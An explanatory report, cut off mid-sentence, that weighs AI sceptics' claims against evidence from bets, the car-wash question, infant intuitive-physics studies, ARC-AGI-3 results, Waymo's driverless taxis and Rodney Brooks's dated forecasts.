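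Traders on the prediction market Manifold have bet on whether Marcus, or somebody in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer but that a leading chatbot in 2028 gets wrong at least half the time. Tricks that resemble hacking don't count. At one point, traders put the chance of success at 43%.

The rule has two weaknesses. Nobody has to test whether teenagers "could certainly answer" a question, and teenagers also slip on easy ones. The rule also doesn't limit how many questions a critic can try, and somebody who tries ten thousand will find three that defeat almost any system or person. It would be fairer to have people write a fixed number of new questions without seeing a model's answers, and then give the questions to both teenagers and models. Marcus's word "easy" also suggests measuring how long an experienced critic takes to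 find a failure. He found about six an hour in 2025. If he and Davis searched for a whole day at the end of 2027 and found none, his prediction would have failed.

The method claim is also hard to test, because Marcus exempted language models combined with symbolic systems. Current models write and run programs, search the web and use other software. If that makes them combined systems, their success does not refute his claim, and he could even cite it as support. To test the claim, he would have to decide which systems count before seeing how they perform.

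### The bet on the end of 2027

Marcus has made one bet with detailed terms. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. (Both promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet really decides who picks the charity.) At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if his chance p of winning satisfies

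2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%.

Four tasks are things the two men expected ordinary adults to be able to do:

- watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise it without inventing anything
- read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries, of the quality of those in the *New York Times*, without made-up facts
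- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it

Many ordinary adults may not be able to write the obituaries. Two tasks need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. A panel of judges decides. A task counts if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried.

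The tasks in the 2024 bet grew out of earlier bets that Marcus offered, including one to Elon Musk. Marcus and Wadhwa's (2022) article on that offer also listed the task of working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 2024 bet left out all tasks that need a body, partly because neither bettor wanted the outcome to depend on advances in hardware. So it tests common sense about stories and people much more than common sense about objects.

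The bet has almost thirteen months left to run. Soon after it began, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, based on 54 forecasters. Marcus himself predicted, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Brundage can lose only two of the ten, so he needs at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery, even if AI does everything else. The discovery is probably his best chance, given AI's recent results in mathematics, if the judges accept a theorem as a scientific discovery. Marcus could therefore win even if AI does all four of the tasks that ordinary adults can do, in which case his win would not be evidence about AI's common sense.

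### Letting language models mark the sceptic

In March 2026 a programmer, davegoldblatt, tried to score the testable claims Gary Marcus had made on his Substack since May 2022. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports 2,218 such claims from 474 posts, and the work is in a public GitHub repository called marcus-claims-dataset. Claude and ChatGPT judged the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Of the claims that could be checked, they judged more to be right than wrong, and Marcus did best on specific technical faults.

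No person verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, the owner said that the main scores came from Claude's judgement, without a published table of evidence for each claim. ChatGPT cross-checked 164 themes against AI companies' documents. The two assessments agreed on the large clusters, such as security flaws and Marcus's predictions of a financial bubble, but not on borderline cases. The owner admitted that having language models judge claims about language models is circular, and said he had no clean answer.

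Agreement between two models is some evidence, because models often disagree. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, gave five leading models 1,000 claims that users had submitted, and the models did not all reach the same answer on 63% of them. But two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Such grading can therefore show roughly which topics Marcus has been right about, and it gives people a list to check by hand. An exact percentage would mean little, partly because 2,218 claims on perhaps 164 themes must include a lot of repetition. If someone writes fifty times that chatbots make things up, that one point is counted fifty times. The percentage also can't show whether language models lack a model of the world, which is what Marcus and Alexander disagreed about.

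### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In early 2026 a question in Marcus's style spread online: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich asked each model ten times to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, without further instructions. Wunderlich works for Opper, which sells access to many companies' models and so has an interest in showing that they differ.

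| Correct answers out of 10 | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | Seven models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and MiniMax M2.1 |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

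Nearly all the wrong answers said that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Some right answers were also badly reasoned. Sonar Pro sometimes chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

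Newer models sometimes did worse. GPT-5 was right seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. One likely reason is that Wunderlich used each company's default settings, under which the later models do little or no reasoning before they answer.

The polling company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said "drive", fewer than most would expect. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers, because 57% of respondents would have had to click at random to produce that score if everyone else answered correctly. The best models of early 2026 were already more reliable than people on this question. Seven models did better than the average person, GPT-5 did about as well, and 45 did worse.

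Later polls by the same company gave similar results. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models, walking got 36 of 49 votes. Both polls included small, cheap models. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, recommended walking, while Claude Opus 4.7 said "drive" in another Opper poll. None of these polls included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the question is now so well known that a right answer from them would prove little.

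Experiments with instructions suggest that the models have the knowledge they need. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six conditions, with the car wash 100 metres away. Without instructions, the model was never right. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%, probably because a model that has to state the task writes down that the car needs washing. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), got 100 right answers out of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instruction. When the researchers put the instruction inside long prompts like those companies use in their products, the score fell to between 0% and 30%.

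One question can't show how common the problem is, so Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Each asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, paying with a photograph of banknotes and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. In July 2026 the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote questions until a strong model got them wrong and kept the ones that worked best.

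Wu and colleagues then asked models about the same impossible premises without the task. The models could often state the fact they had just ignored, for example that water runs through a slotted spoon. This counts against Marcus's explanation that the knowledge is missing, but supports his prediction that failures would stay easy to find. Models also often recognised that a task was impossible and helped with it anyway, as the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions.

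## How do machines compare with infants in what they expect and how they learn?

Researchers can't ask a baby whether water runs through a slotted spoon, as they can a language model, so developmental psychologists measure how long babies look at things. In a well-known 1987 experiment, Renée Baillargeon of the University of Illinois sat infants of about four months in front of a screen hinged to a table like a drawbridge. The screen swung back and forth through a half circle until the infants grew bored. Baillargeon then put a box in its path. In one version the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung through the whole half circle, as though the box behind it had vanished.

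The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, even though they had already grown bored of that movement. When there was no box, they showed no such preference. Apparently they expected the box to still be there and to stop the screen. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. Critics have objected that infants may stare for simpler reasons, such as liking more movement. A long look shows only that an infant can tell two events apart, not why it looks longer at one of them.

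Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard and others concluded from many experiments of this kind that infants have core knowledge, a few early and perhaps partly inborn systems for dealing with objects, other agents, number and space. In this theory, infants expect objects to keep existing when hidden, to move along connected paths and not to pass through one another. These expectations make up much of what researchers call intuitive physics.

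Researchers can give the same test to a program that predicts how a video will continue. The program's "surprise" at each frame is the difference between what it predicted and what the video showed. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) uses a typical scoring rule. It averages the surprise over all frames of each video in a matched pair, one possible and one impossible, and counts the pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher average. Guessing scores 50%.

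In one matched design, a ball is either present or absent before a screen hides part of the scene, and either present or absent afterwards. The ball can be there both times or neither time, but it can't appear or vanish. Each first half and each second half occurs equally often in possible and impossible videos, so a model can't succeed just by rating balls as surprising.

A model's prediction error is only a rough counterpart to how long a baby stares. A fluttering leaf is hard to predict but breaks no law of physics, and averaging the error over a whole video can hide a brief surprise in one corner. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) attempts to evaluate surprise locally instead.

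### What video models expect of objects

In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind had an early success with a system called PLATO. They trained it on 300,000 short computer-made videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding, none of which showed an impossible event. PLATO's predictions were then less accurate for impossible events than for possible ones on all five principles they tested, including persistence and solidity. The effect appeared after as little as 28 hours of video. But the researchers had given PLATO the outline of every object in every frame, and similar networks that received pictures not divided into objects did much worse. This result gives some support to Spelke's view that a learner benefits from starting with the idea of an object.

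Outlines turned out not to be essential. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Meta reported on V-JEPA, a network that learns from ordinary videos by predicting parts that the researchers have hidden. It predicts a list of numbers that summarises the missing part, rather than each point of the picture, so it doesn't have to predict where every leaf will be. On IntPhys, a test from 2019, V-JEPA judged 98% of the pairs correctly. Even a version trained on only about a week of video did better than chance, which is 50%. Models that predicted the picture itself, and language models that answered in words, stayed close to chance.

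Later in 2025 another Meta team released a harder test, IntPhys 2, with 1,416 videos of more realistic and complicated scenes. People were right almost every time, while most models again scored about 50%. One likely reason is limited memory. Meta's newer V-JEPA 2 takes in only a few seconds of video at a time, so if an object stays behind a screen for longer than that, the model's input contains no trace of the object. By the scoring rules used for other claims, machines had first demonstrated intuitive physics by 2022 but were still not reliable at it by the end of 2025.

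V-JEPA 2 had learned from more than a million hours of video, but it may have done poorly because internet videos are unlike what babies see. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tests this idea with SAYCam, a collection of recordings from head cameras that three small children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 472 hours of video show long, unscripted stretches of everyday life. Training V-JEPA on them did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. This is evidence against the idea that video from a child's view is enough by itself. It is weaker evidence that such a model couldn't learn from a child's whole experience, because most infants have been awake for more than 472 hours by the age of four months.

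Work from 2026 is divided. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) trained in three small simulated environments. The model's surprise consistently rose when the researchers suddenly moved an object to a random place. This test is easier than the drawbridge test because the infants had to keep track of a box they couldn't see. *The Flip Test* (2026) argues that video world models still fail to learn the actual state of the world they depict.

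Models that answer questions about pictures have a different pattern of strengths. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Yijiang Li, Qingying Gao and colleagues tested 230 models on twelve abilities that develop in childhood, from object permanence to understanding what a tool is for. The models did worse on the early, simple abilities than on the later ones, and increasing model size improved the early ones less, or not at all. The researchers also altered questions so that the usual answer became wrong. Larger models often did no better on these, which suggests that some of their correct answers to the original questions came from repeating the usual answer. These results fit Moravec's paradox, but they cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

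### What infants expect of people

Infants also form expectations about what other people will do. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon had 15-month-olds watch an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while the actor couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when the actor reached for the box that now held the toy, as if they expected the actor to act on a false belief about where it was. Attempts to repeat infant experiments about false beliefs have had mixed results.

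Gala Stojnić, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2023) directly compared infants and machines on simple expectations about goals. They showed the same animations to 11-month-olds and to neural networks. A shape kept moving to one of two objects, and then the objects changed places. The infants expected the shape to go to the same object in its new place. The networks did not learn to expect this, even though they had trained on many similar animations.

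### A hundred thousand times as many words

Critics now put less weight on what machines can't do and more on what it takes to teach them. Estimates of how many words children hear vary widely, but a common upper figure is 100 million by the age of about twelve. Meta trained its language model Llama 3, released in 2024, on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words:

11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 110,000

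The model therefore needed about 110,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard.

Words are only part of what a child takes in. Tan and colleagues point out that language models get much more language than people but much less data of every other kind. LeCun has tried to put a figure on the rest. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the total is

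16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the training text of a large language model contains. The comparison favors the machines, because most of what the eye sends barely changes from one moment to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and acquire common sense without any visual input.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, with much of the text taken from simple books and speech to children. In the first year, the best entries did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Much of English grammar can therefore be learned from the amount of language a child hears. But on a 2024 test of everyday facts about objects and people, the BabyLM models did only a little better than guessing. In that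 year's category for learning from words and pictures together, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turned 19 classic experiments with children into multiple-choice questions and gave them to two BabyLM models. The one trained on 10 million words averaged 52%, and the one trained on 100 million averaged 54%. More text improved scores on some tasks, such as physical cause and effect (from 64% to 100%), and apparently lowered them on others, such as working out a causal structure (from 82% to 18%). Each task had only eleven questions, ten of them variants of the first, so a model misled by one wording could fail nearly all of them. The averages are more informative and show little gain from ten times as much text. Dhole notes that most of these tasks are trivial for frontier models when put into words. Those models have also been trained on a great deal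 of text about the original experiments.

A neural network can learn some words from recordings of a single child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from one of the SAYCam children, about 1% of the child's waking life between 6 and 25 months. Their network learned to match 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances the child heard at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This refutes the claim that a network without built-in knowledge of language can't learn any word meanings from so little experience. But the words it learned were mostly names for visible things, such as "ball" and "car", and it couldn't talk.

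A baby doesn't start from nothing either, and some researchers count evolution as the child's pre-training. But evolution can't have supplied the words that a language model reads and a child never hears, because the human genome is too small. Its roughly three billion letters would fit into 750 million bytes, far less than a language model's training text. Children must therefore inherit mostly a good way of learning, and very few facts.

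### Gopnik's little scientists

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks children learn so much from so little because they experiment. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, she described a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, but got none of it into his mouth. Gopnik suspects such play is much more systematic than it looks, and that cameras on enough babies would show this.

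The best evidence comes from the blicket detector, a toy that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on top of it. In experiments that Gopnik and David Sobel published in 2000, children aged two to four needed only a few demonstrations to work out which blocks were blickets. Four-year-olds have done better than adults when the toy followed an unusual rule and needed two blocks at once. Gopnik argues that adults have learned from long experience to expect a single cause and need a lot of evidence to give up that expectation, while children have fewer fixed expectations and try stranger ideas.

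Children also choose which evidence to collect. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. When the levers had always moved together, so that nobody could tell which one raised which toy, the children tended to keep playing with that box when offered a new one. Those who had already seen what each lever did preferred the new box. Infants also explored objects that had behaved unexpectedly in a 2015 Johns Hopkins University study, described in Scientific American's *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children*. Infants who saw a ball seem to pass through a wall banged it to test whether it was solid, and those who saw it seem to float dropped it.

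The other half of Gopnik's account is that children can try things that don't work because somebody feeds and protects them. In the Scientific American article, the roboticist Jun Tani made the stronger claim that a robot can't develop like a human child unless somebody looks after it as they would a child.

Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology" that, like writing, print or a library, passes on what people have already found out. When the economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing her, objected that newer models reason and prove theorems, she replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in human text. She said a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent, though it won't change the world as print did. She was less firm about the future, saying we would have to see.

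Some results from 2023 supported Gopnik. With Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is most like a compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. On such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 95%. The best language model chose it 75% of the time and the worst 8%. However, the ten-point gap between the best model and the children is weak evidence that machines and children differ in kind, and the test covered only models available in 2023.

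Nor is curiosity beyond machines. Around 2005 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built it into Sony's robot dog AIBO. The reward was the fall in the robot's prediction error:

reward = earlier error − later error

A robot rewarded for its prediction errors might watch a flickering television forever, because it could never learn to predict the flicker. A robot rewarded for reducing its errors loses interest both in what it can't learn and in what it already knows. Robot dogs rewarded this way taught themselves to grasp objects and to exchange sounds with another robot. Oudeyer still saw a long way to go, and in 2018 he completely disagreed with people who expected human-level machine intelligence in 10 or 20 years. The question of timing remains open until 2028 at the earliest.

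Gopnik also said she would be impressed, and would change her mind, if models designed experiments that revealed something about the world that the people around them didn't know.

### A game without instructions

A test of this kind appeared five months later. The AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In 2019 Chollet had proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, instead of by the skills it has. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about ten times as long.

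Both lasted for a while and then fell. The winners of public contests solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. On ARC-AGI-2 the winning score was 24% in 2025, at 20 cents a puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026 it was 91%. By November 2026 the best commercial model, GPT-6.2, had reached 95.8%. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to. For instance, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code.

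*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the replacement, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use at most a few keys and a pointer. Nothing explains the controls, the rules or how to win, so the player has to learn them by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and built the games from Spelke's core knowledge: objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things act on purpose.

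The score depends on the number of actions. If a person who is good at a level needs h actions and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

S = (h ÷ a)²

with a cap for machines that are faster than people. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. The square makes middling scores hard to read, because a machine that finishes every level but takes 20% more actions than the person gets only 69%. Low scores are easier to interpret. The organisers stop a model at about five times the human number of actions, so one that finished everything at the last moment would still get about 4%. A score below 1% therefore means that it left most levels unfinished.

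| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores come from games that the foundation keeps private. The July score is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). Most of the later scores are from ARC Prize's results page and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

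In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down after each move. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July how these changes affected GPT-5.6. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember thoughts they haven't written down. The adapted setup also contains no hints about the games, unlike some software that researchers wrote for particular games. In one case, such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

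For Gopnik's claim, how the models succeeded matters more than their scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used those rules to plan its moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A weaker model can work in a similar way with the right software. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent on a freely available language model. The agent tries a short series of actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. This is close to what a child does with a blicket detector. The agent scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. By contrast, the winner of a preview contest in 2025 mostly looked for actions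 that would change the picture, and scored 12.6%.

Marcus was impressed, and he felt vindicated because the rules GPT-6 Astra wrote were the kind of symbolic model he had long called for. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key open question was how robust this ability was, and that success on the test did not prove general intelligence.

The result refutes one reading of Gopnik's claim, that systems trained on human text can only pass on what people have written and can't find things out by experiment. Nobody had published the rules of the private games. The foundation can't rule out that developers trained their models on similar games after March, but a model that has practised on other games still has to discover the rules of a new one.

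Much of Gopnik's position still holds. People gave the models each game and told them to win, whereas the boy with the avocado chose his own problem. In the games, nothing happens until the player acts, only a few actions are available, and nothing breaks. The designers also knew the rules already, so the models did not meet Gopnik's demand for a discovery that was new to everybody. In July, Gopnik (2026) was still defending a difference between children and machines in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

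The test compares machines with adults, and how a four-year-old would do is unknown. Ten members of the public played each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two of the ten players solved each game, not that all of them did.

### From "cannot do" to "cannot learn as cheaply"

The argument about data is older than most of the failures of critics' earlier claims, though some critics may have retreated to it after their own claims failed. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in 2019, when language models could do little, and the Scientific American article of 2018 had already criticized the go program AlphaGo Zero for needing millions of games to learn what people learn from far fewer. Either way, the argument counts as a new claim and does not make any of the older ones correct.

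It is also a better claim than most of them because it can be measured, though the answer depends on the unit a critic chooses. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people did, but at a higher cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The human testers played about nine games in a session and received at most $140, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $20 a game. That gap may not last, since Frieder's agent got through its games in nine hours on a single graphics card.

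Machines still train on enormously more words than children hear, and the claim that they cannot learn from as little as children do remains open. To refute it, researchers would have to train a system on no more language and video than a child has taken in by a given age, and show that it can match children of that age on new problems. The BabyLM models come close only on grammar. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the start of the game, which leaves out both what the model learned beforehand and what the human players learned in childhood.

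Needing a lot of data to learn also matters less for a machine than for a child. Every child has to learn from the beginning that hidden things still exist, but a company can train a model once and then copy it. If a billion people use a model trained on 11 trillion words, that is 11,000 words for each of them, about as many as a small child hears in a day. The claim that infants learn from less data is therefore a strong one about how minds learn, but it is a weak basis for predicting what machines will be able to do. It matters most for predictions where data is scarce and nobody can make more, as with rare events, or where a machine can practise a skill only in the physical world, at the speed of a real arm.

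## What happened to the claims about driving, walking and using hands?

Machines have practised driving in the physical world far more than any other skill. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard asked which work would stay with people. One of their examples was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic.

Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, explain why computers seemed unlikely to take over the left turn. A computer can take over a task if somebody can put the information into a form it can use and express the processing as rules. The left turn seemed to meet neither condition. The driver relies on the sight and sound of the street and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, and nobody can state the rules for combining them.

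Dreyfus's defenders could say that he was right about hand-written rules. Levy and Murnane can't use that defence, because their "rules" included neural networks and other statistical models fitted to past cases. They thought the left turn was beyond these models too, and put it in the same class as writing a legal brief. They added "at least today", and they were right at the time. In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, with no traffic. The best vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles.

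The example did not hold up as a forecast. In 2007 DARPA held another race, on a closed air base, where vehicles had to turn left across a stream of cars driven by people. Six teams finished. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the 2004 book by far the best work on its subject when it appeared, but noted that driverless cars had begun to overturn its conclusion within a few years.

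The turn is difficult for people as well. At a plain green light, with no green arrow, the driver has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic, as Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes. If the turn takes five seconds and the oncoming cars travel at 20 metres per second, the gap must be at least

20 × 5 = 100 metres

A driver turning left has to judge oncoming traffic from a distance while watching for pedestrians on the side street. Early cars from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were bad at this. According to *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers*, several neighbours in Chandler, Arizona, said they hated the cars, which hesitated too long at a left turn near the company's office.

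Waymo served 14 American cities by September 2026, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Sacra, an investment research company, puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in November. Each week, those cars were covering some six million driverless miles and giving more than half a million rides, according to FutureSearch. In California, the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, as Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Those empty miles are bad for profits, but the cars still have to drive themselves.

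Waymo (2026) compared its first 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any injury, whoever was at fault. An earlier study by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. No published figure separates left-turn crashes from other crashes at intersections.

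Waymo produced these figures itself, though outside researchers have reviewed the methods. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison are for surface streets, and the company cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. The mileage is also too small to show much about deaths. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to kill only two or three in 220 million. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and it is enough to conclude that machines now make this turn reliably on mapped streets.

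### Brooks's dated forecasts

Rodney Brooks has kept the best record of his predictions among the sceptics. He used to run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

Most of the forecasts have the form "NET 2028" ("no earlier than 2028"), which means that the event will not happen before 1 January 2028 and may never happen. "BY 2028" means that the event will have happened by then. A few items have both dates, and these are the best test of Brooks's judgement because he can be wrong in either direction.

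The table lists his robotics and AI items and their status under the scoring rules used for the other claims. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics, the technical press and then the popular press turn against deep learning | BY 2017, 2018 and 2020 | No clear test |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | No clear test |
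| The press and researchers stop using the Turing test to measure progress | NET 2022 | Held, by Brooks's account |
| People agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Disputed |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | First date held; Brooks calls the second too optimistic |
| A robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | First date held; second open |
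| A robot gets around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | First date held; others open |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
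| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands its own existence, or understands that of humans as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks scores some of these differently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he marked both robot forecasts for 2028 as correct, eighteen months early, because he saw no real progress on either. He will probably be right, but the dates have not passed. He also counts language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, arriving on time in 2023. They are big, but they are deep learning, so it is hard to see how they go beyond it. He may have scored himself too harshly on conversation, because chatbots have been able to store notes about earlier conversations since 2024.

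A film released in 2019 by an American car manufacturer and a robot company nearly proved Brooks's parcel forecast wrong. In it, a two-legged robot got out of a van, climbed three steps and left a package at the door, but Brooks's wording requires the robot to put the package inside.

Forecasts that something will not happen soon are usually right, so Brooks's record should be compared with that of people who expected quick results. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* includes twenty forecasts he had collected about self-driving cars, all made by senior executives up to 2017. Eighteen of the events should have happened by the end of 2025. By Brooks's own count none had, but he has a strict definition of self-driving.

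### Is a taxi driverless if people help it from a distance?

The most important item on Brooks's list was a driverless taxi service in a major American city, "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations", which he predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He added in 2018 that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already worked this way. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. By his strict standard it did not count, because people were helping the cars.

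According to Brooks, Waymo relies on three groups of helpers. Passengers can call customer agents from inside the car. Other staff look at pictures from the cameras and send instructions, such as to turn left instead of right or to ignore traffic lights that have lost power. Gig workers, who find jobs through an app called Honk, earn around $20 to go to a stranded car and, for example, close a door that a passenger left open.

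On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco showed how much the cars depended on this help. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at intersections and blocked traffic.

Waymo maintains that its staff give advice and do not drive. In February 2026 Waymo reported that about 70 of these advisers were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that drove four million miles a week. It declined to tell Senator Edward Markey how often the cars ask for help, as The Verge reported that month. Brooks thinks it is every few miles, and the staffing figures give a rough limit. Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of the week makes 11,760 hours of work, so each hour covers

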